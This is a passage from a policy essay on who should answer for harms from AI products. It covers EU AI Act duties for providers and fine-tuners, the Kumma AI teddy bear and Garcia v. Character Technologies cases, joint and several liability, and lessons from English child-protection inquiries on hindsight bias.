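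The Act uses "deployer" much as BSA does, for an organisation that uses a system in its work. A deployer of a high-risk system must follow the instructions, have competent people oversee the system, check that the input data is suitable, and monitor how the system performs. According to Teichmann, it must also keep the system's logs for at least six months. A deployer that has reason to think the system poses a risk must stop using it. Reed and colleagues note that most of these are duties to take care. A hospital, for example, must have a monitoring system but does not have to guarantee that no patient will come to harm.

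A model provider's documents are necessarily general. The provider has to record the known biases in its training data, but it doesn't have to predict how the same model might create different risks for a bank in Frankfurt and a bank in London. A toymaker might likewise learn that a model's filters weaken in long conversations without learning what the model would say when playing a teddy bear.

Much of this system has not started yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect on 27 July, postponed the high-risk duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the starting date for model providers. EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general purpose AI models* gives the dates for those companies.

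| Duties | When they apply |
|---|---|
| Providers of new general-purpose models | Since 2 August 2025, with enforcement by the European Commission since 2 August 2026 |
| Providers of general-purpose models already on sale before 2 August 2025 | By 2 August 2027 |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as some toys | From 2 August 2028 |

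Products already on sale get further relief. If a toymaker lawfully sells even one unit of a high-risk toy in July 2028, it can keep selling the same model for years without meeting the new requirements, provided it doesn't significantly change the design. A toymaker that updates its toys over the internet may not know which updates count as significant changes.

### When a company takes over the provider's duties

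A law that assigns duties by role also has to deal with companies that change roles. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, the official text as amended in July, lists three ways for another company to become the provider of a high-risk system. The company can put its own name on one already on the market, substantially modify one that remains high-risk afterwards, or give an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk, for instance by turning a general chatbot into a tool for rejecting job applicants.

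The original company then stops being the provider of that system, but it must still give the new provider enough technical documentation to check that the system complies, describe the system's known limitations and the ways it fails, and allow access for testing. The July amendments spelled out these duties and added fines for breaking them. This should help with the commercial secrecy that Reed and colleagues describe.

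But there is a large exception for companies that have clearly specified that their systems must not be changed into high-risk ones. Under Article 25, they don't have to help, even if they never check what their customers are doing. Google, for example, banned the use of its AI in products for minors but did not ask PIRG's testers whether they were making one. A ban on high-risk uses would be just as easy to write and ignore. A customer that broke it would take on all the provider's duties and lose its right to the original company's help.

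Another part of Article 25 may restore some of that help. The provider of a high-risk system must have a written agreement with any company supplying a model or component for it, setting out what information and access the provider will receive. It is unclear how this requirement fits with the exception. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported in June that the EU's AI Office was still writing guidelines on responsibilities along the chain and on what counts as a substantial modification.

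### The one-third guideline for fine-tuners

Article 25 covers finished systems. For models, a fine-tuner can become the provider of a modified model under the Act, but the Act doesn't specify how much the model has to change. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) specify this. They are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

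Under the guidelines, a fine-tuner becomes a model provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission treats fine-tuning with more than a third of the computing used to train the original model as an indicator of such a change.

Suppose the original training took 10^25 operations. The one-third threshold would then be about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, and a fine-tune that takes 10^20 would have to be about 33,000 times larger to reach it.

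But 10^20 operations is still a lot of training. A common rule of thumb puts the computing needed at

C ≈ 6 × N × D

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model) and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of words, in the training text. If the model has 100 billion parameters, 10^20 operations are enough to train it on about 170 million tokens, roughly the text of a thousand novels. A company could use that much text to make a cautious assistant flirtatious, or to make it agree with everything a child says, and still be nowhere near the line.

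Fine-tuning normally leaves the number of parameters the same, so 6 × N cancels out when the fine-tuner's computing is divided by the original computing. The guideline therefore measures the amount of new text relative to the amount of original text. The Commission chose a relative measure so that people who modify small models would not be at a disadvantage compared with those who modify large ones. But the measure does not reflect what the new text teaches the model.

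If a fine-tuner can't find out or estimate how much computing the original model took, it uses a substitute line: a third of 10^25 operations for a model in the systemic-risk class, or a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. Suppose a developer used 10^26 operations and a fine-tuner adds 10^25. A fine-tuner that knows the original figure has used only a tenth of it and stays below the line, while one that doesn't know is at about three times the substitute line. Fine-tuners therefore have a good reason to ask for the original figure.

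The European Commission concedes that few modifications may currently meet its criterion, and describes it as mainly forward-looking. The one-third figure is only an indicator, so a smaller fine-tune could count, but a model that has become warmer or more willing to talk about sex hasn't obviously become more general or more capable. The people who trained image models on particular women for Civitai probably fell far short of a third too, although they greatly changed the images the models would produce of those women.

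It is reasonable to set the line so high, because many hobbyists and small firms modify models and most of them have nothing useful to tell a regulator. If a fine-tuner also sells a finished product, the rules for systems can cover it, but a company that only fine-tunes can be missed. In the invented homework app, the fine-tuner made the model friendlier and passed it to the company that built the app. The fine-tuner would fall below the line, so it would not be a model provider, and it would not be the system's provider either. The developer's documents would describe the model before the change. If the app was high-risk, the Act would require a written agreement between the two companies. Otherwise, it might not require anyone to document the change that mattered most to the child.

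### Who would have to do what for the Kumma bear

If FoloToy sold its Kumma bear in the EU, OpenAI would be the provider of the model and FoloToy the provider of the finished system. The bear that PIRG tested ran on GPT-4o. OpenAI released that model in 2024, so it would have until August 2027 to meet the model provider's duties for GPT-4o. The duties would apply immediately to GPT-5.1, which came out in November 2025.

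FoloToy's duties would depend on whether the bear was high-risk. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that an AI system in a product such as a toy must meet two conditions to be high-risk. The AI must be a regulated product itself or a "safety component" of one, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product.

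Kumma might well meet the first condition. Its chatbot has no safety function, but AI also counts as a safety component if its failure would endanger someone's health or safety. The draft includes wrong outputs among possible failures and psychological trauma among possible harms, and telling a small child how to light a match seems a fairly clear danger.

The second condition is harder to judge because it depends on toy safety law. Under the July amendments, an assessment required solely because of radio interference does not count, so the bear's wireless connection would not be enough to meet it. The European Commission expects many consumer products, such as smart home appliances, to fall outside the high-risk class. The table therefore shows both possibilities as they will stand once all the rules apply.

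| Task | If the bear is high-risk | If it is not |
|---|---|---|
| Document the model's general limits | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Assess the finished bear before sale | FoloToy | Nobody under the AI Act, though toy safety law still applies |
| Agree what information and access the toymaker gets for its own checks | OpenAI and FoloToy, in writing | Nobody, beyond the general documents |
| Monitor the bear after sale | FoloToy | Nobody under the AI Act |
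| Ask whether a new customer makes toys | Nobody | Nobody |
| Tell the toymaker's next supplier why the last one cut it off | Nobody | Nobody |

Often no one would have the deployer's duties, because, as Teichmann explains, a deployer is someone who uses AI in a professional capacity. A nursery that bought a high-risk AI teddy bear would have to supervise it and stop using it if it seemed dangerous. A family at home would not be a deployer, so the Act would not require anyone to supervise the bear while a child talked to it. It would be unreasonable to fine parents for failing to keep the bear's logs, but exempting them leaves more for the toymaker to do.

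The last two rows describe problems that arose in the Kumma case. The companies' roles were clear enough, but the law had not assigned either task to anyone.

### Risks that fall between clear roles

Opponents of dividing duties by role say its basic weakness is that every company can do what the law requires and still leave a danger that nobody has to deal with, much as the risk AR posed to others fell between the remits of Prevent, child protection and early help. More precise definitions may not help, since precise remits were part of the problem in Southport.

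Some risks also come from combining several companies' work, like the friendlier model and the long memory in the homework app. Under a rule that each company should answer for its own part, it's unclear who should test the two together.

Overlapping duties can reduce such gaps. The EU used them in its ban on AI systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, which took effect on 2 December 2026. Under the European Parliament and Council regulation, a provider may not put a system on the market if its purpose is to make such images, or if they are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the system lacks reasonable safeguards. A deployer may not use any system to make them, and neither party can excuse its own breach by blaming the other.

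However, lawmakers can only write overlapping duties for harms they have foreseen. For unforeseen harms, supporters of dividing duties can add a default rule that names the company that must act when nobody else clearly has the job.

Data protection law already works rather like this. BSA cites it as a precedent for matching duties to roles, because it distinguishes the "controller", which decides how and why to use personal data, from the "processor", which handles the data on the controller's behalf. But the controller also has a general responsibility for the outcome. Reed and colleagues describe how the Dutch tax authority used an automated scoring system that marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected fraudsters. The authority argued that no human had personally decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection regulator rejected this, because an organisation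 that chooses to use such a system is responsible for how it uses the results. (Reed and colleagues add that regulators tend to be lenient with organisations that have followed official guidance, so in practice the duty is less strict than it looks.)

The European Commission has a default rule for models too. Suppose a developer outside the EU clearly forbids anyone to use its model there, but a toymaker puts the model in a bear and sells it in the EU anyway. The toymaker then counts as the model's provider, even though it may know nothing about how the model was trained. If FoloToy had replaced GPT-4o with a model on those terms, it would have had to document training that another company had carried out.

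A default rule can therefore assign a job to someone without giving them the means to do it. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) make a related legal argument in *Law at the Speed of AI*. They treat an AI system as a stack of layers, from the computers it runs on to the records of what it did, with different companies controlling different layers. They argue that recording a company further down the chain as the owner of the whole system does not in itself make it responsible for layers it cannot control, and that liability for a failure in one layer should go to whoever controls it.

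The argument rests on economic theory about ownership, not a court ruling, and the paper promotes its own scheme for registering AI systems. It is still a good answer to any developer hoping that a default rule will relieve it of responsibility. If FoloToy's name were on a register, parents would know whom to call, but FoloToy would not become responsible for how OpenAI trained GPT-4o.

Dividing responsibility by layer works less well when no single layer has failed, as with the homework app. The default duty would then have to include testing the finished product, and the company that assembled it is the obvious choice to do so. It can test the product without seeing inside the model, just as PIRG found out what was wrong with Kumma by talking to it.

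For AI toys, a default rule might require the company whose name is on the product to deal with any risk that the law has not given to someone else, until another company accepts that duty in writing. The rule would require acceptance because, in Southport, others thought Prevent had the lead role when it had never agreed to take it. The toymaker would also need a right to information from its suppliers, as Article 25 gives some providers, and the route back up the chain that Brown recommended.

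As with a single accountable owner, ignorance should not be an excuse. Reed and colleagues observe that a company that monitors its AI closely collects evidence that a regulator can use against it. Blycha and colleagues report a similar warning from the legal scholar Noam Kolt that a company may benefit from exercising less control over an AI agent (a system that acts on a user's behalf) if its liability depends on that control. A default duty should therefore cover whatever reasonable testing of the finished product would have found.

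The rule also needs to name a second company to take on the duty when regulators can't reach the first. When a developer uploads a general-purpose model to a hosting site, the European Commission treats the developer as the provider, not the site. That is sensible when the developer is a large company. If regulators treated models hosted on Civitai the same way, the default duty would fall on thousands of people who are hard to identify, so it would have to pass to Civitai.

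With a default rule of this kind, dividing duties by role comes close to naming an accountable owner. FoloToy would answer for the finished bear under either approach, but dividing duties by role would also give OpenAI duties that it could not pass to FoloToy through its terms of service. If lawmakers made it part of OpenAI's role to ask what a toymaker was building, a regulator could take action against OpenAI for selling a model without asking.

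## The case for making every contributor liable

Regulators can fine a company for neglecting its duties, but the fine does not pay for an injured child's care. Suppose a child copies what a talking toy told her about lighting matches and is badly burned. Her family may find that the toymaker has gone out of business and that the AI developer and the shop blame each other. Supporters of shared liability would let the family recover the whole loss from any company that is liable for it, and leave the companies to divide the bill among themselves.

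They argue that the companies are much better placed than the family to work out who did what. The companies hold the contracts, test results and logs, while the family has only the toy, whose software may have changed since the accident. The companies also chose to do business with one another and could have checked whether the others were careful and insured, whereas the child had no say in which companies were involved.

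### A bill for £1 million

Lawyers call this rule joint and several liability. Suppose the burned child's loss is £1 million, and a court attributes 60% of the fault to the toymaker, 30% to the developer and 10% to the online marketplace. The toymaker is insolvent and uninsured.

| | Share of fault | Pays if each company owes only its share | Pays under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
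| Toymaker | 60% | Nothing, though it owes £600,000 | Nothing |
| Developer | 30% | £300,000 | £750,000 |
| Marketplace | 10% | £100,000 | £250,000 |
| Family receives | | £400,000 | £1,000,000 |

The figures in the last column apply if the two solvent companies split the missing £600,000 by their relative fault. The developer was three times as much at fault as the marketplace, so it covers £450,000 of the shortfall and the marketplace covers £150,000. The family can collect the full £1 million from the marketplace without waiting for the companies to agree, and the marketplace must then claim £750,000 from the developer.

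If the insolvent company's share of the fault is s, each remaining company pays its own share divided by 1 − s. Here 1 − s is 0.4, so the two remaining companies each pay two and a half times their share. If the toymaker had been 90% at fault, each would pay ten times its share.

If all three companies could pay, each would end up paying the same amount under either rule. Joint and several liability matters most when one of them is bankrupt, based abroad or impossible to identify, which may well be true of a small toymaker or an anonymous fine-tuner.

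Joint and several liability also gives companies a reason to check on one another. Suppose a developer expects one in every 1,000 toymakers it supplies to cause a loss like this one. If the developer owes only its own share, each toymaker costs it an average of £300, insured or not. Under joint and several liability, a toymaker that could not pay would cost it an average of £750. The developer would then have reason to spend up to £450 making sure that the toymaker had insurance. Checking for insurance would be an improvement on most of the sign-up checks that PIRG tested.

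### What the family still has to prove

Joint and several liability applies only to companies that are already liable, so the family must still prove its case against at least one company that can pay. Making that easier requires other rules, such as strict liability.

English courts faced a harder version of this problem in claims over mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos causes. Workers who had breathed in asbestos at several jobs could not prove which employer's fibres had made them ill. In 2002 the House of Lords, then the highest court, let them claim against any employer that had wrongly added to the risk. In *Barker v Corus* (2006), it decided that each employer should pay only for its share of the exposure. Many of the employers no longer existed, so families stood to lose much of their compensation. Parliament restored joint and several liability for this disease within three months.

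Judges have kept the exception for uncertain causes narrow, so a family suing AI companies could not count on it. But the episode shows that lawmakers will sometimes make a surviving company pay more than its share so that a victim is fully compensated.

### The EU's new product liability rules

The EU has come closest to making every contributor liable. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, the EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 9 December 2026. The injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

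Software counts as a product. A chart from IAPP (2024), an association of privacy professionals, lists software built into other products, software run as an online service, and AI systems. It also lists intangible components, so a model that answers through a toy can count as part of the toy. The rules exclude free and open-source software that its makers develop or supply non-commercially.

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), companies that are liable for the same damage are jointly and severally liable, but the conditions for each company's own liability must be met first.

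| Company | When it is liable |
|---|---|
| Toymaker | The finished toy was defective |
| Developer | Its model was a defective component that made the toy defective |
| Fine-tuner | It supplied a defective component, or substantially modified a product outside the original maker's control and put it back on the market |
| Importer | The toymaker is based outside the EU |
| Warehouse and delivery firm | The toymaker is based outside the EU and has no importer or representative there |
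| Online marketplace | Shoppers would reasonably think it was the seller or controlled the seller, and it fails to name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month |

For a Kumma bear sold in the EU, FoloToy and its importer would be the obvious defendants. A claim against OpenAI would be harder, because a component maker has a defence if the defect came from the design of the finished product. OpenAI could say that its model was safe enough for adults and that the mistake was putting it in a bear. The family would reply that a model which gives dangerous instructions late in a long conversation is defective in any product. The directive does not settle which of them is right, so it is unclear whether OpenAI would have to pay a share of the compensation.

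The directive may cover some fine-tuners that fall below the European Commission's one-third guideline for model providers, because a small amount of training could meet the directive's test. That test, which applies where safety law has none of its own, is whether someone changed the product's performance, purpose or type in a way its maker had not foreseen, and made it more dangerous.

The directive also helps claimants prove their case. If a claim is plausible, a court can order a company to disclose what it knows, and must presume that the product was defective if the company refuses. Where technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant who shows that a defect was likely can also benefit from a presumption.

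All of this applies only if someone has suffered a kind of harm that the law covers. Medically recognised psychological injury counts, but a child's distress at a sexual conversation does not unless it amounts to such an injury. PIRG's findings about Kumma would not have been enough on their own for anyone to have a claim.

### Google's part in Garcia v. Character Technologies

An important early test of a technology supplier's liability in the United States was a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida. He died by suicide in February 2024 after months of intense conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app whose characters imitate fictional and real people. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its two founders and Google.

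In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). As judges must at that stage, she took Garcia's allegations as true and decided only whether they would amount to a valid claim.

According to the allegations, the founders developed a chatbot model called LaMDA while working at Google. Google refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. The founders left in 2021 to start Character Technologies, which Google later supplied with cloud computing. In August 2024 Google agreed to a $2.7 billion deal that included a licence to Character Technologies' model, and rehired both founders.

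Garcia argued that Google had made a component of the app. Under Florida law, a component maker can be liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it took a substantial part in building the component into the product and this made the product defective. Judge Conway held that merely publishing technology similar to what the app used would not be enough. But she let the claim continue because Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology to the app's design, and that the app could not have existed without Google's computing chips.

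Google strongly disagreed. A spokesperson said in Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* that Google "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it. Garcia's lawyer, Matt Bergman, called it historic that a company supplying the underlying technology could be liable as a component maker.

The ruling may not reach many other suppliers. *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes technology that began at Google, was taken elsewhere by the engineers who left, and then partly returned. OpenAI had no such history with FoloToy. To explain substantial participation, the judge cited an earlier case in which designing car seats together with the carmaker was not enough to make a supplier a substantial participant. A developer that sells the same model to everyone on standard terms has probably participated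 less than that supplier did.

Judge Conway also let Garcia argue that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies. Aiding and abetting requires the helper to have actually known of the wrongdoing, so it isn't enough that the helper should have known. To show knowledge, Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its own models. The helper must also have given substantial assistance, which doesn't include routine business services. The judge thought Google's services might qualify because Google had allegedly tailored them to Character Technologies' needs.

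Like other rules that depend on what a company knew, these tests could reward a supplier for staying uninformed and uninvolved. If Google had never studied the risks and had sold only a standard service, the case against it would have been weaker.

The judge treated the app as a product only for claims about its design, such as the lack of age checks and the characters' human mannerisms, and not for claims about the ideas it expressed. In testimony to the US Senate that September, Garcia (2025) criticised another design choice, a memory that "captures a psychiatric profile of our kids". Kumma's advice about matches is harder to classify, because the words express an idea but the failure to block them is a matter of design. The defendants had also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, covered the chatbots' words, but Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage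 that the words were speech.

In January 2026 the parties told the court that they had agreed to settle, and families in several other states reached similar agreements. They did not disclose the terms. No court resolved the speech question or decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused Sewell's death, or whether Google had supplied a component. The order concerned Google as a supplier of technology, so it gives little guidance on the liability of the app stores that carried Character.AI.

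### The proposals in Congress

Some members of Congress want to settle part of this through legislation. Eastland (2026) reports in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* that the Trump administration has also embraced legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety, which sets up disputes over who will pay.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, has the broadest liability clause. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an article in the newsletter *Transformer*. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) had instead emphasised civil penalties for companies that break the rules. Penalties normally go to the government, so a victim would need the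 liability clause to get compensation.

The clause would be most useful to someone like the owner of a computer system that an AI model breaks into. It might not help a child with a talking bear, because the child is using the product and may not count as a third party. The clause also names only the developer. Unless the final text preserves claims against other companies, it could work more like nuclear law, which channels liability to one operator, than like shared liability.

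A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy comes closer to shared liability, but for a narrower set of harms. It would make both the operators and the developers of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The CLAIM Act, a draft from Representative Lori Trahan, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). All three measures are still proposals.

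### When suppliers leave instead of checking

A supplier may also leave the market to avoid a larger bill. Suppose the developer in the example earns £500 from each toymaker before paying for any injuries. On an uninsured toymaker, it makes an average of £200 if it owes only its own share, but loses an average of £250 under joint and several liability. Turning away every small toymaker might be cheaper than finding out which ones have insurance, especially as a court would judge with hindsight what the developer should have foreseen.

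Something similar happened with medical implants. In the 1980s a small Texas company, Vitek, made jaw implants containing a small amount of Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants broke down inside patients, Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, and many of the patients sued DuPont. DuPont won nearly all of the cases but spent tens of millions of dollars defending them. It and other suppliers then cut back sales of materials for permanent implants, and in 1998 Congress passed a law protecting most such suppliers from these claims. A supplier may therefore withdraw even if it usually wins in court, simply because it is the only company left worth suing.

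Patients needed those implants, whereas many child safety groups would be pleased if AI developers stopped supplying makers of toys for three-year-olds. But the toymakers may find another supplier, as FoloToy apparently did. A toymaker could also download a free model whose developers have no money and no way to cut off the toymaker's access. The family would then have lost a developer that could pay compensation and intervene.

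Withdrawing a product that does more good, such as a reading aid for disabled children, would be a real loss. A cap on the supplier's liability might keep the supplier in the market, but the family would again bear any loss above the cap.

### Paying for someone else's fault

Large companies object that joint and several liability makes them pay because they are rich. The standard example is a woman who was injured on a go-kart-style ride at Walt Disney World when her fiancé drove into her. A jury found her fiancé 85% at fault, the woman 14% and Disney 1%. In 1987 the Florida Supreme Court upheld a judgment requiring Disney to pay 86% of the damages.

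Florida has since abolished joint and several liability for most injury claims, including product liability. Even if Garcia had won her product liability claims against both companies, each would probably have owed only its own percentage of the damages. A ruling that suppliers can be sued is therefore not enough to make every contributor to an AI harm liable for the whole loss.

The Disney result looks unfair, but in the toy example the child is blameless, and somebody has to bear the missing £600,000. The developer and the marketplace at least made money from the toy. They have a stronger complaint if they could not realistically have discovered the danger, which may be true of a marketplace facing a £250,000 bill.

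Lawmakers can compromise. In most injury cases in California, defendants share liability for economic losses such as medical bills, but each owes only its own share of the compensation for pain and suffering. Compulsory insurance would deal with more of the problem. If the toymaker had to have £1 million of cover before selling the toy, its insurer would pay the £600,000 and the other companies would pay only for their own faults.

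### Contracts that move the bill

Companies can also use contracts to change who finally pays. A developer might require the toymaker to indemnify it, meaning to repay whatever the developer has to pay an injured child. If the marketplace demands the same, the toymaker owes £1 million even though it bears only 60% of the fault. A small company that needs a model and a place to sell its toy may have to agree, because the standard contracts that Cobbe and colleagues describe leave little room to negotiate.

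The EU directive does not prevent this. A company cannot use a contract to escape its liability to the injured person, but companies can still agree between themselves who bears the cost. The directive also lets a small software supplier ask the manufacturer that uses its software to waive the right to reclaim compensation from it. This usually doesn't fit AI toys, because the software supplier may be one of the richest companies in the world and the manufacturer may be a start-up.

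An indemnity is worth only what the company giving it can pay. A solvent toymaker would reimburse the developer, which would then have less reason to make its model safer, but if the toymaker is insolvent, the developer is left with the £750,000 bill. A careful developer would therefore check the toymaker's bank balance and insurance, but might not check whether the toy was safe. The toymaker's insurer might check instead, since it would be paying for any accident, but the toymaker would first have to find an insurer willing to cover AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use standard wording that excludes generative AI from general liability policies.

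Lawmakers could forbid a developer from passing on the cost of its own faults. In the example, the developer would always bear at least £300,000, but could still seek repayment of anything it paid on the toymaker's behalf. This rule would preserve more of the developer's incentive to be careful than joint and several liability does alone.

### Suing a council in England

English child protection developed with far less help from damages claims. In *X v Bedfordshire County Council* (1995), five siblings sued a council that had for years received reports of their severe neglect without taking the children into care. The House of Lords rejected their negligence claim. Police, doctors, teachers and social workers had all been involved, so Lord Browne-Wilkinson thought it unfair to single out the council. He said that making them all liable would lead to "almost impossible problems of disentangling"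 what each was responsible for. He also worried that social workers would become too cautious if families could sue.

The number of agencies involved therefore counted against the children. Joint and several liability is meant to prevent that by compensating the victim first and leaving the defendants to divide the liability among themselves. In 2001 the European Court of Human Rights found that the United Kingdom had failed to protect four of the siblings from inhuman treatment and had given them no effective remedy, and it awarded them compensation.

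English judges now rely less on those policy arguments, but most such claims still fail. *Poole Borough Council v GN* (2019) concerned two brothers, one of them severely disabled, whose neighbours harassed the family for years. The Supreme Court held that a council is not generally liable in negligence for failing to protect a child from other people. It can be liable if, for example, it created the danger or took on responsibility for the child's safety, but investigating and monitoring a family is not usually enough. In 2023 the court took the same approach and rejected claims against two more councils over abuse by parents or a parent's partner.

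A council owes a duty of care to a child it has taken into care. Victims can bring human rights claims over some serious failures, usually for smaller sums, and victims of violent crime can get compensation from a state scheme without showing which agency made a mistake. But a family whose child died at home after several agencies closed the case will often have no negligence claim against any of them.

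FoloToy could not rely on this rule, because it made the bear that gave the dangerous advice. Judge Conway drew on a similar principle in *Garcia*, holding that the defendants had a duty to take precautions because releasing the app had allegedly created a foreseeable risk that they could control. But a family suing a hosting site that had only failed to stop its users might need a specific law to make the site pay damages.

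The agencies face so few damages claims that much of what is known about their conduct comes from inquiries. The Southport Inquiry could demand documents and question witnesses to establish what each agency had known. Garcia's lawsuit might have produced a similar account of what Google knew about the risks of its technology, but the companies settled on undisclosed terms. The agencies in Southport could not have ended a public inquiry by settling.

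## The case for learning before blame, and the problem of hindsight

Lawsuits can compensate people for injuries, but they also give people a reason to keep quiet. An engineer at a toy company who admits to skipping a test may be giving evidence to a family's lawyer. Similarly, a social worker who admits to not reading a file may lose their job. In *Decision making under uncertainty in child protection*, Eileen Munro, who led the government's 2011 review of child protection, argues that many organisations punish errors and that their workers respond by hiding them. She also thinks most errors come from working conditions, badly designed tools and ordinary habits of reasoning. On this view, an inquiry should find out why the wrong action seemed sensible at the time and leave punishment to other bodies.

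### Slow to change their minds

In *Common errors of reasoning in child protection work*, Munro (1999) studied 45 British inquiry reports published between 1973 and 1994. She sorted their criticisms of professionals by type of error and compared the pattern with psychological research on how people reason. The reports ranged from pamphlets to thick books, so a criticism might be missing from a short report only because there was no room for it.

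A quarter of the reports criticised nobody, because their authors thought the death was unpredictable given what people then knew about child abuse. Where reports did find fault, the most persistent complaint was that professionals were slow to revise their judgements. In 14 cases, professionals had looked into an allegation and decided that the risk was low or that there was no abuse. The inquiries generally accepted that first decision, but more allegations followed in every case, and the inquiries criticised professionals for investigating these poorly. One social worker found no cause for concern about a girl called Leanne White, then ignored reports from two other sets of neighbours.

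In each of ten cases, social workers accepted the account that fitted their existing view of the family. They believed all seven children who denied being abused or said their injuries were accidents, and none of the three who said they were being abused.

Professionals also gave too much weight to vivid and recent information. Sixteen reports criticised them for neglecting the family's history, and in eight cases social workers had not looked at their own files. Messages also changed as people passed them on. Relatives of a boy named Darryn Clarke told the police that they could not find him and that his mother's boyfriend might injure him. By the time the message reached a senior social worker, it was about a little girl at a known address who might be neglected. He visited the address, found nobody in, and did nothing more until the relatives raised the alarm again.

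Hindsight could have distorted the main finding, that people were slow to revise their judgements. Such slowness does harm only if the judgement is wrong, and inquiries usually examine cases where it was. Munro accepts that the sample is biased, but she also cites a study of 120 case conferences, the meetings at which agencies discuss a child. In that study, later conferences usually endorsed the first assessment even when it was deficient. This result did not come from inquiries into deaths, so it is good independent support.

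Her remedy is for professionals to treat a judgement as a hypothesis and try to argue the opposite case. She suggests doing this one to one with a supervisor, because groups tend to agree and people at case conferences rarely disagree openly.

### Asking why an action made sense

Three-quarters of the inquiries in that study concluded that professional error had contributed significantly. Munro (2005) points out in *Improving practice* that investigators had reached similar figures for plane crashes and for accidents with anaesthetics. Every cause has an earlier cause, so investigators have to stop somewhere. Most stop when they find something familiar and abnormal, such as a broken rule, which also gives an angry public somebody to blame.

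Engineers responded by treating human error as the start of an investigation, and Munro proposed that child protection do the same. The investigator first works out how the situation looked to the person who made the mistake, which Munro calls the person's "local rationality". The Climbié inquiry, for example, criticised Victoria's social worker for not getting a clean copy of a smudged fax from a hospital. The social worker later explained that the fax was 19 pages long and she could read the covering letter. The letter wrongly said that the doctors had no child protection concerns, so chasing a better copy hardly seemed worth the time. Munro thinks it is debatable how far this excuses her, but it is a more useful explanation than carelessness.

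Next, the investigator looks at three layers of influence on that decision. The first is the individual's knowledge, attention and conflicting goals. Victoria's social worker had never handled an abuse investigation before and had a caseload of 19 families, seven more than the staff handbook allowed. The second layer is the resources and tools available, including the forms and procedures that earlier inquiries had added. The third is what the organisation's managers reward and how they support their staff. In 211 days, the social worker received 30 minutes of supervision, from a manager who was becoming seriously mentally ill.

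Then the investigator asks how the layers affected one another. In a companion article published in German translation, Munro (2009) explains that people who are stuck on a wrong judgement usually need someone with a fresh view to correct it, normally the supervisor in social work. Victoria's social worker had therefore lost her main protection against this error, the most common one in the 45 reports. The inquiry acknowledged her working conditions but still held her responsible. She lost her job and was added to the official list of people unsuitable for work with children.

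Finally, the investigator looks for ways to redesign the job so that ordinary people can do it. Munro's example is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station, where the control room had more than 600 alarm lights. Each was useful on its own, but so many flashed at once that the operators could hardly tell what they meant. A presidential commission mainly blamed the operators, but a later study focused more on the alarms, which the designers had added to make the plant safer.

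*Learning together to safeguard children*, a guide from the Social Care Institute for Excellence (SCIE), turned this approach into a method for case reviews. The method would also suit the Kumma bear case. An investigator would ask whether FoloToy's testers had held only short conversations with the bear, whether OpenAI had told them that filters can weaken in long ones, and whether FoloToy was hurrying to sell toys before Christmas. The answer might simply be that more testing would have cost more money, which would explain the decision not to test more but would not excuse it.

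### Why reviews still stop at what happened

Official guidance in England stopped asking case reviewers to judge professionals in 1999, but reviewers have since learned less than hoped. The Child Safeguarding Practice Review Panel's *Learning Support and Capability Project* (2025) found that reviews often explained what had happened but not why, and that the resulting plans addressed frontline practice but not the surrounding system. The findings drew on interviews with safeguarding partners, independent reviewers, families and practitioners, and on focus groups with health and police staff.

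One reason is that reviewers like recommendations whose completion somebody can check. A council can easily show that its staff attended a course or received a new form, but it is much harder to set a deadline for junior staff to start challenging consultants. Some local partners also saw little point in making national recommendations because they thought the Panel was not receptive. A health worker complained that reviewers assume practitioners lack knowledge and so recommend more training, when the real problems are culture, leadership and resources.

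Unlike the NHS, child protection has no shared framework for identifying what contributed to a serious incident. In the study, some practitioners still associated reviews with blame and worried about their careers. The study was small, but it suggests that telling reviewers not to judge people is not enough to make those under review feel safe or to make the reviewers curious.

### How knowing the outcome changes a judgement

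To understand why an action made sense, reviewers have to set aside what happened afterwards. In *Hindsight ≠ Foresight* (1975), the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed how hard this is. He gave students a short account of a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal that began in 1814, and listed four possible endings. He did not tell one group how the war had ended, and he told each of the other four groups that a different ending was the true one. All the students then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

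| Ending | Average estimate by students told no ending | Average estimate by students told this ending was true |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate, no peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

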